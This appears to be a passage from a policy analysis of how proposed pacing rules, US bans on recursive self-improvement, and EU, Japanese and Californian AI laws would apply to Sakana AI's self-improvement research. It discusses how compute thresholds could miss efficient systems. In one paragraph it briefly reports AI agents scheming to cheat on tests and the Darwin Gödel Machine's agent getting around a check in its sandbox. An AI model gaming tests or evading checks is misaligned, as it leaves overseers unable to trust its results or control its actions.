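Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November with principles for a US law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier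 as a whole.

The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposals as rules for all frontier AI companies. Sakana AI probably isn't a frontier company, and its planned Sawara Small is unlikely to be much stronger than existing models. The limit might even give the lab a small advantage. Suppose Anthropic had to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research but released it to customers after 30. The Agentic Scientist could use the model for AI research two months before Anthropic's own researchers could. A law could make customers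 wait too, but Anthropic would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming in its customers' accounts.

Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for the November plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

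A law that covered small labs like Sakana AI could protect the leaders from competition, because audits and resident evaluators would take a far larger share of a small lab's budget than of Anthropic's. If small labs were exempt, most of the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Exempting labs that use less compute would answer much of the concern about competition, but it would also let an efficient lab avoid the rules.

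Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the plan was much too weak and called Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate. In Häggström's example, self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

### Bans proposed in Congress

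In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar any "person or entity" from developing a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of disempowering humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

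In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, the magazine Reason reported. Representative Ro Khanna has separately proposed a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

What a ban on self-improving AI covered would depend on how it defined self-improvement. Under Anthropic's definition, it would cover nothing that Sakana AI has published, because none of the company's systems builds its own successor without people. Under the broadest academic definitions, it would cover even the notes ALE-Agent writes for itself, along with much ordinary software. Takuya Akiba's "fractional RSI", in which Sawara does a growing share of the work on its next version, falls between these extremes. Lawmakers would have to set a limit on that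 share, and inspectors would need a way to measure it.

Reason objected that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalize today's AI. The wording gives some support to this, since current models already match people at many kinds of intellectual work and the summary doesn't define "broad range."

A US ban would not normally apply to research that a Japanese company does in Japan. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Export controls could affect Sakana AI sooner than a treaty, because the company relies on American chips and models.

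### The laws that already exist

Japan's AI law places few demands on the lab. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and use. The act set up a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a basic plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. But the act has no compute threshold, licensing system or fines for AI developers. The government may have more influence through grants of computing time, like the one Sakana AI won in 2024, because it could attach safety conditions to them.

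The European Union's AI Act is stricter and can apply to a Japanese company that offers a model in Europe. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. But the Act generally exempts research on a model before its release, which is when a self-improvement loop would run.

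California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also address the risks of using their models internally, which makes the law more relevant to self-improvement than a rule that applies only once a model is released. New York has adopted a similar law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state transparency laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

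A common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The table compares some training runs with the two thresholds. The estimate for The Agentic Scientist assumes that its H100 chips ran at their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. The last row assumes 40% of that speed, a realistic figure for a large run.

| Training | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
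|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model in ShinkaEvolve's load-balancing test | At most 5 × 10^20 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| All 70 of The Agentic Scientist's unsteered projects | At most 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 | 18% | 1.8% |
| One month on 10,000 H100 chips | 1.0 × 10^25 | 104% | 10% |

Sakana AI's published experiments are far below both thresholds. The laws count each model separately, so even the second row overstates the relevant total. Sawara Small's size is still undisclosed, but if it resembles the hypothetical model, it will also stay below both thresholds.

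However, troubling behaviour doesn't start at a threshold. In September, the sponsors of three US state laws pointed to AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent also got around a check, though only inside a sandbox.

### What a compute threshold would miss

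Regulators base thresholds on compute because they can estimate it before training starts, and because the most capable models have usually needed the most of it. If Sakana AI is right that self-improvement works on modest compute, capability would depend less on compute, and the thresholds would miss the systems they are meant to catch.

If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today and better methods cut that to a third every year, it would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, well below both thresholds. Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but would then cover more and more harmless models. No training threshold, however low, would cover improvements to a scaffold, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine made without training a model.

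A global pause would also become much harder to enforce. Huge data centres are difficult to hide because they use so much electricity, but thousands of universities and companies could afford an experiment that needs 250 hours on one chip. Anthropic's plan for a verified agreement among leading labs assumes there are few labs to verify.

If Sakana AI is wrong, the thresholds work better and it matters less whether they cover the lab. Its methods could still speed up research at Google or OpenAI, but those companies' largest models would be above the thresholds anyway. The evidence so far fits this case better, because Sakana AI's successes with limited resources have been on narrow tasks.

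The outcome also depends on what "modest" means. In its June announcement, Sakana AI called Japan's compute "large by global standards but modest next to the hyperscalers". A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips fits that description and could cross the EU threshold in a month and California's in less than ten months. A national project on that scale would therefore fall under at least one compute rule, while a search on a university's budget would fall under none.

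The European Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities, autonomy and number of users. This would cover unusually efficient models better than the threshold does, but officials have to know that a model exists, and testing every small lab's models would be expensive. A rule could also apply to the activity, for example by requiring human approval before an AI system replaces the model it runs on. That would cover the third phase of Sakana AI's plan without restricting most of its current research.

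For now, it is more practical to control the lab's work through the companies that supply its models. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Fortune (2026) reported. Decisions like these affect a lab in Tokyo that rents such models, even if no AI law covers the lab. They would affect Sakana AI much less once Sawara was good enough to do the research. If Sakana AI releases Sawara's weights as planned, it won't be able to take them back from anyone who has downloaded them.
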